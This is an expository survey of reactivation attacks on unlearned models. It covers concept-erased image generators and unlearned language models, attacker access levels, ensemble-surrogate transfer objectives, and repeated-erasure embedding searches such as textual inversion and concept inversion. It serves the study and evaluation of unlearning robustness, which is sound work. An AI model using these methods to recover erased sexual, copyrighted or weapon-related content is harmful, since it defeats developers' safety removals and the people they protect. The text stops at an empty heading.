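# Adversarial prompts that transfer between unlearned models

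## Unlearning, reactivation attacks and what the attacker can access

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. Researchers call this material the forget set and the altered model an unlearned model. The forget set may be a list of documents, one person's photographs, or something much less well defined, such as a painter's style or the knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Deleting the files does nothing to a model that has already trained on them. Training spreads their effect over the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The model also uses these weights for unrelated material.

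*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "unlearning" to Cao and Yang, who coined it in 2015, and most of the early work to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", which someone may invoke after a company has trained a model on their data. Developers have since also used unlearning to remove copyrighted books or an artist's style from a model, to stop it from producing toxic or sexual content, and to remove knowledge that could help in developing biological, chemical or cyber weapons. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) surveys further uses, such as removing speakers' voices from a speech generator at their request. Unlearning in image generators is usually called concept erasure,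 and its aim is to stop the generator from depicting a chosen object, style, person or kind of content.

### The retraining standard

The yardstick for unlearning is a second model, which in most cases nobody builds. It is the model that would result if the developer threw the old one away and trained again from scratch on everything except the forget set. Write $D$ for the training data, $F$ for the forget set, $A$ for the training procedure and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the data), so $A(D)$ stands for a whole distribution of possible models. Exact unlearning requires $U(A(D), D, F)$ to have the same distribution as $A(D \setminus F)$, the models trained without the forget set. Methods for large models rarely achieve this, and a common relaxation asks instead that for every set $R$ of possible models

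$$\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), D, F) \in R] + \delta,$$

and that the same inequality hold with the two models exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, someone who receives a model can hardly tell whether it came from unlearning or from retraining. Setting both to zero gives back the exact version.

Retraining would meet the standard by definition, but the cost is an obstacle. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari et al., 2023) points out that a developer would have to train a new model for every request.

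A model retrained without the forget set can still produce some of what the set contains. Suppose a photographer asks a company to remove her pictures of lighthouses. A model trained on everyone else's pictures will still draw lighthouses, as should the unlearned one, so a prompt that makes it draw one doesn't show that unlearning failed. If the company instead wanted to remove lighthouses altogether, the unlearned model should be compared with one that never saw a lighthouse, and the few pictures in the forget set serve only as examples of what to remove. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the photographer's case "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour.

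In *Position*, by contrast, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified set of data and propose names such as suppression or editing for the rest. Most authors use the one term for both. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters for attacks, which mostly target models whose developers wanted to remove a concept. It is often impossible to list every training example that shows the concept, so testers have no retrained model to compare against and use a cruder test, prompting the model for the concept and checking whether it appears.

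### The methods under attack

These image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps until a picture is left. The generator turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers, the prompt embedding, and a text encoder combines these lists into a representation of the whole prompt. A second network, the denoiser, predicts the noise to subtract at each step. The text influences the picture through this network's cross-attention layers.

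Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced, fine-tunes the denoiser using only the name of the concept. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise at step $t$ once with the concept $c$ in the prompt and once without, and the edited model learns to reproduce

$$\epsilon(x_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)],$$

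where $x_t$ is the noisy picture and $\eta$ sets how hard the training pushes away from the concept. Concept Ablation (CA) trains the generator to respond to the concept as it would to a broader "anchor" concept, so that a request for one breed of dog might yield just a dog. *Forget-Me-Not* (2023), or FMN, prescribes no substitute; it weakens the attention that the denoiser pays to the concept's words. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training run at all. It computes new cross-attention weights directly from a least-squares formula, which redirects the chosen concepts and holds a list of others as steady as possible. These are mostly methods of 2023, but they have stayed in use as points of comparison: *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still measures new work against ESD, CA and UCE.

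*Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual objective for language models as a sum of two losses. One makes the model unlearn the forget set, and the other, weighted by $\lambda$, protects performance on the data the model should keep. Gradient ascent is the simplest choice for the forgetting loss. It raises the model's prediction error on the forget set, where ordinary training would lower it, but the model may soon degenerate into incoherent output. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also raises this error, but its loss compares the current model with the original, and a parameter controls how far the two may drift apart, which makes the training more stable.

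### Suppression and removal

Gandikota and colleagues presented ESD as permanent removal that "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". There is reason to doubt this, because all six methods start with a model that has learned the material and change its response to certain inputs, usually those that name the concept or closely resemble the forget set. None of them retrains the model without the forget set. A generator may stop painting in an artist's style when the prompt contains the artist's name, while the weights that produce the brushwork and palette stay mostly unchanged, so some other input might still produce the style.

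Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models*, argue that erasure shifts the mapping from text to image but leaves the model able to generate the visual content. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, similarly hypothesize that erasure amounts to "input filtering". Developers had tested their models on the offending words and related prompts, so a method that blocked only those would have passed. For language models, Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as methods that suppress output likelihood. Both make certain answers less probable under certain prompts, but neither guarantees a model that resembles one retrained without the data to be forgotten. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model trained to forget J.K. Rowling, which cannot answer when asked directly who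 wrote *Harry Potter* but names her when the question describes the books' magical world by its places.

So a wrong answer or a blank picture could mean either removal or suppression, and a model may well lie somewhere between the two. Telling them apart takes a more determined attempt to extract the material, such as a reactivation attack. In this attack, the attacker searches for an input that makes an unlearned model produce the forgotten material without any change to its weights. The search usually works by raising a score for how strongly the material appears in the output. For a language model, the attacker might append a short string of tokens (words or word fragments) to a question. For an image generator, the attacker often alters the prompt embedding, which can take values that belong to no word in the vocabulary. This gives the search much finer control than choosing among existing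 words.

The condition about the weights separates these attacks from another family, in which the attacker keeps training the model. Pham and colleagues rule that out for their attacker because fine-tuning on enough pictures of the erased concept would trivially bring it back. The result would also be hard to interpret, since the model could have learned the concept anew from those pictures. Fine-tuning is still a concern for anyone who publishes an unlearned model's weights.

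A milder form of the same doubt applies to reactivation attacks. An attacker who tunes a prompt embedding against photographs of a person may encode some of the likeness in the embedding itself. A tester can check for this by repeating the attack on a control model, a comparable model that never learned the material. Pham and colleagues did this on a small scale. They trained one image generator on every handwritten digit and another on all but one, then ran the same embedding search on both.

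### Four levels of access

The search needs some way to find out whether an input is getting better, and this depends on what the attacker can reach.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute gradients through it. The gradient shows how each small change to the input would change the score, so the attacker can use it directly to guide the search. Pham and colleagues study a white-box attacker who has the erased generator's weights, knowledge of the erasure method, example pictures from an image search and a fair amount of computing power. A developer's own auditors always have access to the weights, and outsiders have it whenever the developer releases them.

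Sometimes the attacker can access only the text encoder, which converts the prompt into a form the denoiser can use. Image generators often contain an encoder that anyone can download, and ESD and UCE edit the denoiser without changing the encoder. The attacker then has an exact copy of the encoder but cannot see what the denoiser does with its output. Ring-A-Bell, an attack that Han and colleagues use for comparison, needs only this access. It compares the encodings of prompts with and without the concept to find what the concept contributes. It then searches for words whose encoding carries the same content, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates.

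An attacker with query access can send prompts to the target and read the outputs, as any customer of an online service can, but has no access to gradients. The attacker can approximate a gradient by changing the prompt slightly and comparing the outputs, or can have a language model propose new wordings. Sarwar and colleagues include a cap on the number of queries in their general formulation of reactivation attacks. The cap matters a lot in practice because such a search can use many queries, and a provider can limit them or notice the pattern.

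At the fourth level, which includes transfer attacks, the attacker has no contact with the target until the final test. The attacker does the whole search on surrogate models, which they can use freely, and then applies the finished input to the target unchanged. The obvious surrogate is the original model from before unlearning, if it is public. The attacker can also run an unlearning method on that model and attack the result. Han and colleagues' attacker has the original Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, but knows neither the target's weights nor the unlearning method used. Yuan and colleagues include a similar case for language models, in which the attacker optimizes on the original model. For a model behind a company's interface, this may be the only preparation open to an outsider, although it is hard to determine what a successful attack then proves about the hidden weights.

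These access levels are relative to a particular target. If an attacker prepares an embedding using the weights of a generator edited with ESD, the attack is white-box for that generator and a transfer attack for a second one edited with FMN. A transfer attack can also easily become a query attack by accident. An attacker who tries fifty candidate prompts on the target and reports the best has used the target to choose the prompt, which makes the attack a short query search.

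The attacker also has to deliver the input after preparing it. An attacker can enter a text prompt into any text box, but a prompt embedding needs an interface that accepts raw numbers, which a text-only service doesn't offer. An embedding attack can therefore require no access to the target model during the search and still be unusable against a commercial product.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a detector or judge finds the forgotten material in the output. If $I_i$ is $1$ when attempt $i$ succeeds and $0$ otherwise, the rate over $N$ attempts is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i I_i$. The transfer rate is the attack success rate on a model that was not used to prepare the attack. The no-attack baseline is how often the unlearned model produces the material when asked for it directly.

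In a hypothetical case, a developer has erased the concept of churches from an image generator. An attacker prepares ten prompts on a surrogate model and runs each with ten random starting points, for a hundred attempts per model.

| Input | Model | Images with a church | Name of the rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | Target | 12 of 100 | No-attack baseline, 12% |
| Attack prompts | Surrogate | 80 of 100 | Attack success rate on the surrogate, 80% |
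| Same prompts, unchanged | Target | 45 of 100 | Transfer rate, 45% |

The attack raises the success rate by 33 percentage points over asking directly. If the same prompts also made a control model generate churches in 40 of 100 attempts, the target model's 45 successes would be poor evidence that it had kept any knowledge of churches.

The transfer rate can vary widely with the choice of denominator. Suppose 40 of the 45 successes come from the 80 attempts that had already worked on the surrogate. Counting only those 80 attempts gives a rate of 50%. Another option is to count by prompt, treating a prompt as successful if at least one of its ten images shows a church. If nine of the ten prompts succeed, the rate is 90%, but the baseline must then be counted by prompt too. If plain requests produce a church in 12% of images, and the images are independent, a batch of ten would contain at least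 one church about 72% of the time.

Language-model studies often report scores other than success rates. Yuan and colleagues, for example, use ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the reference answer reappears, in order, in the model's reply. An average of 45% could mean that the model answered 45% of the questions perfectly and the rest not at all, or that it reproduced a little under half of every answer.

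## The attack objective and the surrogate term

In their survey of multimodal unlearning, Sarwar and colleagues write a reactivation attack as a maximization problem:

$$\max_{p,\,z}\; S_\theta(p,z;c) - \lambda_2\,R(z) - \lambda_1\,\Delta(p,p_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{queries} \le Q_{\max},\;\; C(p) \in \mathcal{B}.$$

The attacker chooses the prompt text $p$ and sometimes also $z$, an embedding or other list of numbers that steers the output. The score $S_\theta(p,z;c)$ measures how strongly the forgotten concept $c$ appears in the output of the unlearned model, whose weights $\theta$ stay fixed. For an image generator, the score could come from a detector for sexual content, or from CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a caption. For a language model, it could measure whether the reply answers a question about the forgotten material. An image generator produces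 a different picture from each random starting point, so the attacker usually has to average the score over several pictures.

The other two terms are penalties. $\Delta(p,p_0)$ grows as the prompt moves away from the starting prompt $p_0$, and $R(z)$ discourages extreme values of $z$. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much score the attacker will give up to keep the input close to an ordinary one. The attack also has two hard limits. The attacker may send at most $Q_{\max}$ queries, and the prompt must look harmless on the surface, which the formula expresses as $C(p) \in \mathcal{B}$, where $\mathcal{B}$ is an allowed set. Sarwar and colleagues don't define $C$, but it presumably extracts whatever a filter would inspect, such as the presence of banned words.

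An attacker who wants the input to work on more than one model can add a further term to the objective:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,S_\phi(p,z;c).$$

The survey also leaves $\phi$ and $\alpha$ in the surrogate term undefined. Presumably, $\phi$ stands for the weights of a surrogate model, $\mathbb{E}_\phi$ for an average over possible surrogates, and $\alpha$ for how much this average counts relative to the score on the target. Sarwar and colleagues cite two attacks on image generators for this term, one by Han and colleagues and one called RECALL.

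### Searching without the target

In a white-box attack, the attacker can already compute $S_\theta$, so the surrogate term is a supplement. It keeps the search away from inputs that work only because of a quirk of the model being attacked.

In a transfer attack the attacker can't compute $S_\theta$ or its gradient, and $Q_{\max}$ is zero until the final test. The objective shrinks to

$$\max_{p,\,z}\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,S_\phi(p,z;c) - \lambda_2\,R(z) - \lambda_1\,\Delta(p,p_0), \qquad C(p) \in \mathcal{B}.$$

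The penalties and the limit on the prompt's form carry over because they depend only on the input. Only the surrogate term concerns the forgotten concept, so the attacker must rely on it to distinguish good prompts from bad ones. Dividing the whole expression by the surrogate term's weight $\alpha$ doesn't change which input is best, so only the ratios $\lambda_1/\alpha$ and $\lambda_2/\alpha$ matter, and the attacker can set $\alpha$ to 1.

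The formula doesn't specify which models the average should cover. A sensible choice is to let it describe the attacker's uncertainty about the target. Suppose an attacker knows that a developer started from a public image generator, and thinks it 50% likely that the developer erased the concept with ESD, 30% likely with UCE and 20% likely with FMN. The attacker can run all three methods on the public generator and score each prompt by

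$$0.5\,S_{\text{ESD}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{UCE}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{FMN}}.$$

This number is the expected score on the target if the attacker's copies behave like the developer's and the guesses about the method are sound. If the developer used a fourth method, the number describes three models other than the target, and it is unclear whether it also applies to the target.

### Averaging over several surrogates

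With $K$ surrogates $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, the attacker replaces the expectation by a weighted average:

$$\mathbb{E}_\phi\,S_\phi(p,z;c) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,S_{\phi_k}(p,z;c), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1.$$

An attacker with no reason to favour any surrogate sets every weight to $1/K$. For an embedding the search is then straightforward, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. The attacker runs the same $z$ through every surrogate, computes each gradient, adds them up and takes a small step of size $\eta$:

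$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \nabla_z S_{\phi_k}(p,z;c) - \lambda_2 \nabla_z R(z)\Big].$$

The idea comes from attacks on image classifiers, in which the attacker slightly changes the pixels of a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took five networks trained on ImageNet and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. For each photograph, they chose a false label very different from the true one and tried to make the networks assign it. Reactivation is closer to this "targeted" attack than to an untargeted one, which seeks any error, because reactivation also aims for one particular output.

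When they prepared the altered photographs on a single network, the false label carried over to another network at most 4% of the time, and larger changes to the pixels didn't help. They then prepared the photographs on four networks together and tested them on the fifth, where the false label appeared in 11% to 46% of cases, depending on which network they had left out. These photographs were more distorted (a root-mean-square change of about 30 on the 0–255 pixel scale, against about 23), but larger changes hadn't helped with a single network, which suggests that distortion doesn't explain the gain.

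The attacker also has to decide what to average. Write $q_k$ for the probability that surrogate $k$ assigns to the attacker's label. Liu and colleagues (2016) averaged the probabilities and maximized the logarithm of the result, whose gradient is

$$\nabla \log \sum_{k} w_k q_k = \sum_{k} \frac{w_k q_k}{\sum_j w_j q_j}\,\nabla \log q_k.$$

The fraction is the influence of surrogate $k$ on the next step, and it is largest for the surrogates on which the attack already succeeds. With two equally weighted surrogates at $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_2 = 0.01$, about 99% of the influence goes to the first, which needs no more work. If the attacker instead averages the logarithms, each surrogate gets half. The uneven influence may partly explain why the altered photographs sometimes failed even on the networks used to make them, where the false label appeared in 63% to 99% of cases. Liu and colleagues remark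 that their objective put no direct pressure on any individual network. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) instead averages the networks' raw scores (logits) before converting them to probabilities.

Averaging gradients is also less effective when they point in different directions. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were nearly at right angles to each other. Suppose $K$ gradients all have length 1 and are exactly at right angles. Their average then has length $1/\sqrt{K}$, and a step in its direction raises each surrogate's score by only $1/\sqrt{K}$ as much as an equally long step along that surrogate's own gradient. This fraction is 1/2 for four surrogates and 1/8 for 64.

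Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), none of whom were on the 2016 team, ran into this problem when they combined up to 30 classifiers in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. With plain averaging, the combined gradient shrank towards zero as they added models, until the search nearly stopped moving. They recommend optimizers that reduce the disagreement between gradients or favour directions on which the models agree.

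Unlearned copies of one original model share most of their weights, so they would probably conflict less than unrelated classifiers do. However, none of these experiments involved unlearned models.

### Prompts and differing vocabularies

The update above assumes that the same $z$ has the same meaning in every surrogate. This holds for image generators that share a text encoder, such as a public generator and its ESD and UCE edits, but fails when the encoders differ. An embedding of 768 numbers doesn't fit an encoder that uses 1,024, and even when the lengths match, the same numbers will mean different things in two separately trained encoders.

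Text prompts are harder to optimize because an attacker can't move a word a small distance along a gradient. A common workaround is to use the gradient to estimate how much the score would change if a given token were placed at a given position in the prompt. These estimates form a table with a row for each position and a column for each token in the model's vocabulary. The attacker tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats.

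The attacker can add the surrogates' tables entry by entry if the surrogates share a vocabulary. Unlearned versions of one language model normally do, because unlearning changes the weights but not the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Models from different families don't share a vocabulary, so their tables can't be added this way. One model may store "lighthouse" as a single token where another splits it into "light" and "house". The tables then differ in their columns and also in their rows, because the same prompt has five positions in one model and six in the other.

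The attacker can still average the surrogates' scores by keeping each candidate prompt as ordinary text and tokenizing it separately for each surrogate. To propose candidates, the attacker can use one surrogate's gradient or alternate between surrogates. No single gradient describes the average score, however, so the search needs more trial and error.

The scores also need a common scale. If the score is the log-probability of an answer, one model may split the answer into eight tokens and add up eight terms while another adds up five, so the attacker has to normalize the scores before averaging them.

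### The average and the worst case

A high average can hide a surrogate on which the prompt fails completely. An attacker who wants to avoid this can maximize the lowest score instead:

$$\max_{p,\,z}\; \min_{k}\; S_{\phi_k}(p,z;c).$$

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Three prompts have the following scores on three surrogates.

| Prompt | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 | Surrogate 3 | Average | Lowest |
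| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

An attacker who has only surrogate 1 chooses A, which does badly on the other two surrogates. Across all three, C has the highest average score and B has the highest worst-case score. If each score is the probability of success, and the target is equally likely to behave like any of the three surrogates, C has a 65% chance of working and B has a 55% chance. But if the target behaves like surrogate 3, C almost never works and B works half the time.

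Some averages also favour B. The weighted average is higher for B if surrogate 3 gets more than about 45% of the weight and the other surrogates split the rest equally. Averaging logarithms with equal weights favours B too, because this is equivalent to comparing geometric means, and a score near zero lowers a geometric mean sharply. The geometric means are 0.55 for B and 0.36 for C.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, connect the two objectives through the weights. Taking the lowest score is the same as letting an imaginary opponent choose the weights after seeing the prompt, since the opponent would put all the weight on the worst surrogate. In practice such weights jump from one surrogate to another and make the search unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore penalize the opponent for straying from equal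 weights. In terms of scores to maximize, their objective is

$$\max_{p,\,z}\; \min_{w}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,S_{\phi_k}(p,z;c) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(w_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2.$$

As $\gamma$ approaches zero this becomes the worst case, and as $\gamma$ grows without limit it becomes the plain average. In between, as long as every weight stays positive, the inner minimum works out to

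$$\bar{S} - \frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(S_{\phi_k} - \bar{S}\big)^2,$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average score. The attacker is maximizing the average minus a charge for unevenness. In the example the squared deviations add up to 0.54 for C and 0.005 for B. At $\gamma = 5$ the charge on C is small and C still wins, by about 0.60 to 0.55. At $\gamma = 2$ it loses, by 0.515 to 0.549. The two prompts change places at a $\gamma$ of about 2.7.

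The algorithm alternates between one gradient step on the input and one step on the weights. A large final weight indicates that the surrogate was hard to attack. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) adapts the approach to an attacker who can see only outputs. It did much better on the hardest combination of model and image class than an attack that averaged over all combinations.

Wang and colleagues' ensemble attack aims to fool $K$ surrogate models that the attacker knows, so a gain on those models does not measure transfer to others. Someone preparing a transfer attack needs to know whether prompts with a higher lowest score across the surrogates also do better on models outside the set. They might, because a prompt that works on every surrogate is less likely to depend on a quirk of a few. But optimizing the lowest score also means that one unusual surrogate's score can determine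 the whole search. If erasure has damaged a generator so badly that it draws only noise, its score stays near zero whatever the prompt, and the other models' scores barely affect the search.

Including a control model among the surrogates would make the attack a worse test of unlearning. A worst-case search would then select for prompts that supply the content themselves, since no other prompt can score well on the control. The control belongs in the final test, after the search.

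### Surrogates as a sample

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares optimizing an input on surrogate models to training a model, and trying that input on other models to testing. The surrogates correspond to the training examples. An input can overfit them, as a model can overfit its data, by exploiting features that the surrogates happen to share but the target lacks.

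Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turn the comparison into mathematics. They treat the surrogates as draws from a distribution of models, to which the target also belongs. In the notation used here, with $x$ for the whole input and the penalties left aside, let $L(x) = \mathbb{E}_\phi S_\phi(x)$ be the true average score and $\hat{L}(x)$ the average over the $K$ surrogates. The best possible input $x^*$ maximizes $L$, but the attacker can only find $\hat{x}$, which maximizes $\hat{L}$. The loss from having to rely on a sample is

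$$L(x^*) - L(\hat{x}) = \big[L(x^*) - \hat{L}(x^*)\big] + \big[\hat{L}(x^*) - \hat{L}(\hat{x})\big] + \big[\hat{L}(\hat{x}) - L(\hat{x})\big].$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat{x}$ has the highest sample average of all inputs. Each of the other two brackets is at most the largest gap between $L$ and $\hat{L}$ over all inputs, so the loss is at most twice that gap. The attacker therefore wants a sample whose average stays close to the true average for every input the search might reach.

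The last bracket also shows why the attacker can't trust the score from the search. The search picks $\hat{x}$ because its sample average is high, which is partly luck. A surrogate left out of the search gives a fairer estimate, as in the tests of Liu and colleagues (2016) on the network they had left out, but only if the attacker doesn't also use that surrogate to choose among finished prompts.

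Success on a held-out surrogate is still evidence only about models like those in the sample. If an attacker makes six generators by running ESD with different settings, prepares a prompt on five and succeeds on the sixth, the result supports transfer to a seventh ESD model. It gives much weaker support for transfer to a generator edited with UCE, and hardly any for one retrained without the concept.

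The 2016 results contain a hint of this. Three of the five networks were ResNets. When the left-out network was a ResNet, the four surrogates included the other two, and the false label appeared in 38% to 46% of cases. For VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had no surrogates from their own families, the rates were 24% and 11%. Five networks are too few to show that sharing a family caused the difference. In the same study, attacks prepared on a single ResNet to cause any error at all didn't reliably transfer better to other ResNets.

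The same reasoning explains why ten near-copies are worth little more than one surrogate. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the scores of any two surrogates have correlation $\rho$. An average over $K$ of them is then as precise an estimate of the true average as

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent surrogates would give. With $K = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$, that comes to 1.1. Adding more copies never takes it above $1/\rho$, or about 1.11. Ten surrogates with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 3.6.

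It isn't obvious in advance which surrogates are near-copies. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compares two surrogates trained in the same way from different random starting weights, and tests attacks prepared on each against 100 target models. The estimated transfer rates differed noticeably, so random variation in training can change the rate by itself, and a rate measured from one surrogate is noisy. Unlearned copies of a single original are likely to be more alike than those two classifiers, because they all start from the same weights.

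Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the loss that accounts for this dependence between surrogates. For simple feed-forward networks, both parts of the bound shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ if everything else stays the same. One part also grows with a measure of how dependent the surrogates are. Ordinary learning theory usually assumes independent examples, which would be unrealistic here because surrogates tend to come from similar data and tasks. The theorem still needs some independence, and it gives no guarantee for surrogates that are exact copies of one another because its conditions fail.

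### How many surrogates, and which ones

Yao and colleagues tested their theory on 54 small classifiers, built by combining six architectures, three kinds of data transformation and three strengths of regularization. They prepared attacks on up to 18 of these surrogates at a time, then tried the attacks on a larger network, a ResNet-18. The attacks succeeded more often as the number of surrogates increased, on all three image datasets.

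The evidence that variety among the surrogates helps was weaker. The theory splits the loss into one term for how well the attack fools the surrogates on average and another for how much their predictions disagree, and more disagreement should help the attack. In the experiments, the disagreement term was roughly ten times smaller than the other term over the course of an attack, and about a hundred times smaller on one collection when the number of models was varied, so it hardly affected the outcome. However, the classifiers were all small and trained on the same images, which may have limited the effect of variety.

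The 2024 study by Liu and colleagues covers a wider range. They drew on 64 public classifiers of many designs, prepared targeted attacks on randomly chosen sets of 1 to 64 of them, and tested the results on classifiers outside the pool. The attack success rate followed

$$\text{ASR} = a \log K + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the target model and other details of the attack. Under this rule every doubling adds the same amount. If going from one surrogate to two adds five percentage points, the next five points take two more surrogates, and later on a gain of five points means going from 32 to 64. The rule can't hold indefinitely, since a success rate stops at 100%. It also describes an average over many choices of surrogates. With small sets, the results varied widely according to which models happened to be in them.

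Only measurements support Liu and colleagues' logarithmic rule. They also prove a theorem about how the attack improves with more surrogates, but it assumes independent draws from one distribution, and they note that public classifiers trained on the same images don't satisfy this assumption. The rule appeared only with optimizers that dealt with conflicting gradients. Under plain averaging, more surrogates still helped, but less.

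In a further test, the attackers prepared images on 12 public CLIP image encoders and showed them to commercial models that accept pictures. With the larger of two limits on pixel changes, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, mentioned the attackers' chosen object in its descriptions of 99% of the images when the object was a cat and 52% when it was a car. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from the same period, did so for 91% and 42%. The measure was lenient because it counted any mention of the object and didn't check whether the image still looked natural. Still, the attack worked on models whose weights the attackers had never seen, though its success depended heavily on the chosen object.

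Using more surrogates also takes more computing resources, because the attacker has to run all of them at each step unless the attack uses only some at a time. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), an ordinary ensemble attack on image classifiers needed 18.4 GB of memory and succeeded 45.2% of the time on average over eight targets. A smaller ordinary ensemble needed 13.3 GB and succeeded 40.6% of the time. The study's proposed selective attack matched the higher success rate with the smaller amount of memory, so it seems that an attacker can get part of the benefit of a large set without running all of it at once.

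A well-chosen single surrogate can also make a large difference. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared ordinary classifiers with adversarially trained ones, which are trained on attacked images to resist such attacks. They prepared attacks on one surrogate at a time and measured the targets' accuracy on the attacked images, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
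| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Each figure is an average over 32 pairs of surrogate and target. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the two kinds of target may differ in accuracy even on clean images. Within each column, the hardened surrogate produced stronger attacks, by about 35 percentage points against hardened targets but only about 6 against ordinary ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training gives models similar features and therefore a shared weakness.

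These attacks aimed to cause any error in a classifier, and they may not carry over to recovering one particular concept. For unlearning, the closest counterpart to a hardened surrogate would be a model whose developer had erased the concept again each time an attack recovered it. An input that still worked on such a model could not rely on the weaknesses fixed in earlier rounds.

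## Searching with one surrogate that is repeatedly erased

Han and colleagues attack a surrogate of roughly this kind. Their attacker learns an embedding that makes the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 draw the concept, changes the model's weights so that this embedding stops working, and searches for another. After many rounds, the attacker has a list of embeddings and hopes that at least one also works on a generator from which someone else has erased the concept by an unknown method. In 2024, Han and colleagues tried this on four generators that no longer drew Barack Obama when asked. A detector then recognized him in 55.5% of the images on average, compared with none without the attack.

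### Learning an embedding from pictures

The search builds on textual inversion, which *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced to personalize image generators. A user supplies three to five pictures of something, such as a teapot. The method adds a made-up word to the vocabulary and adjusts only that word's embedding, while the model's weights stay fixed.

At each step, the program adds noise to one of the pictures and has the model predict that noise from a prompt such as "a photo of" followed by the new word. Write $x_t$ for the noisy picture, $\epsilon$ for the noise actually added, and $\epsilon_\phi(x_t, z, t)$ for the prediction of a model with weights $\phi$ when the prompt ends in the embedding $z$. Textual inversion looks for

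$$z^* = \arg\min_z\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\phi(x_t, z, t)\big\|^2,$$

where the average runs over the pictures, the noise and the steps $t$. An embedding that describes the teapot well helps the model to tell the picture from the noise, which lowers the error.

Pham and colleagues turned this into a white-box attack, called concept inversion, by running the same search on an erased model. They used 6 pictures for an artistic style, 30 for an object and 25 for a person. Across seven erasure methods, a classifier recognized the erased object in an average of 57.9% of images generated with the attack, compared with 9.9% when the prompt only named the object. For two erased actors, Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, the figures were 67.1% with the attack and 8.2% with the name alone.

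An attacker without the target's weights could run textual inversion on the original generator and try the result on the target, but Han and colleagues argue that this usually fails.

### Why a plain embedding might not transfer

Han and colleagues learned embeddings for Obama on the original generator and on four unlearned versions of it, then plotted them together. The embeddings fell into mostly separate clusters, one for each model. They suggest this may be because a search on the original model ends up close to the embedding of the concept's name and gets stuck there. Most erasure methods use the name to specify what to erase, so they change the model most near that embedding. An embedding that survives erasure would have to lie farther away, in what Han and colleagues call a low-density region.

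The clusters are weak evidence for this. They show that different models lead to different embeddings, but going by its caption, the plot has no point for the name itself. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) reports a more direct measurement, which suggests the opposite. The paper used plain textual inversion to find 50 embeddings for Van Gogh's style and compared each with the embedding of his name. The cosine similarities centred on 0.0. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles, and unrelated embeddings with hundreds of entries usually score close to 0.

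The measurement makes closeness to the name doubtful as a general explanation, but it doesn't refute the diagnosis for Han and colleagues' own experiment, because Van Gogh's style and Obama's face are different targets and where a search ends can depend on its starting point and step size. Even if the diagnosis is wrong, the attack could still work, as long as repeated erasure pushes the search towards embeddings that the developers' methods happen to miss.

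### The loop

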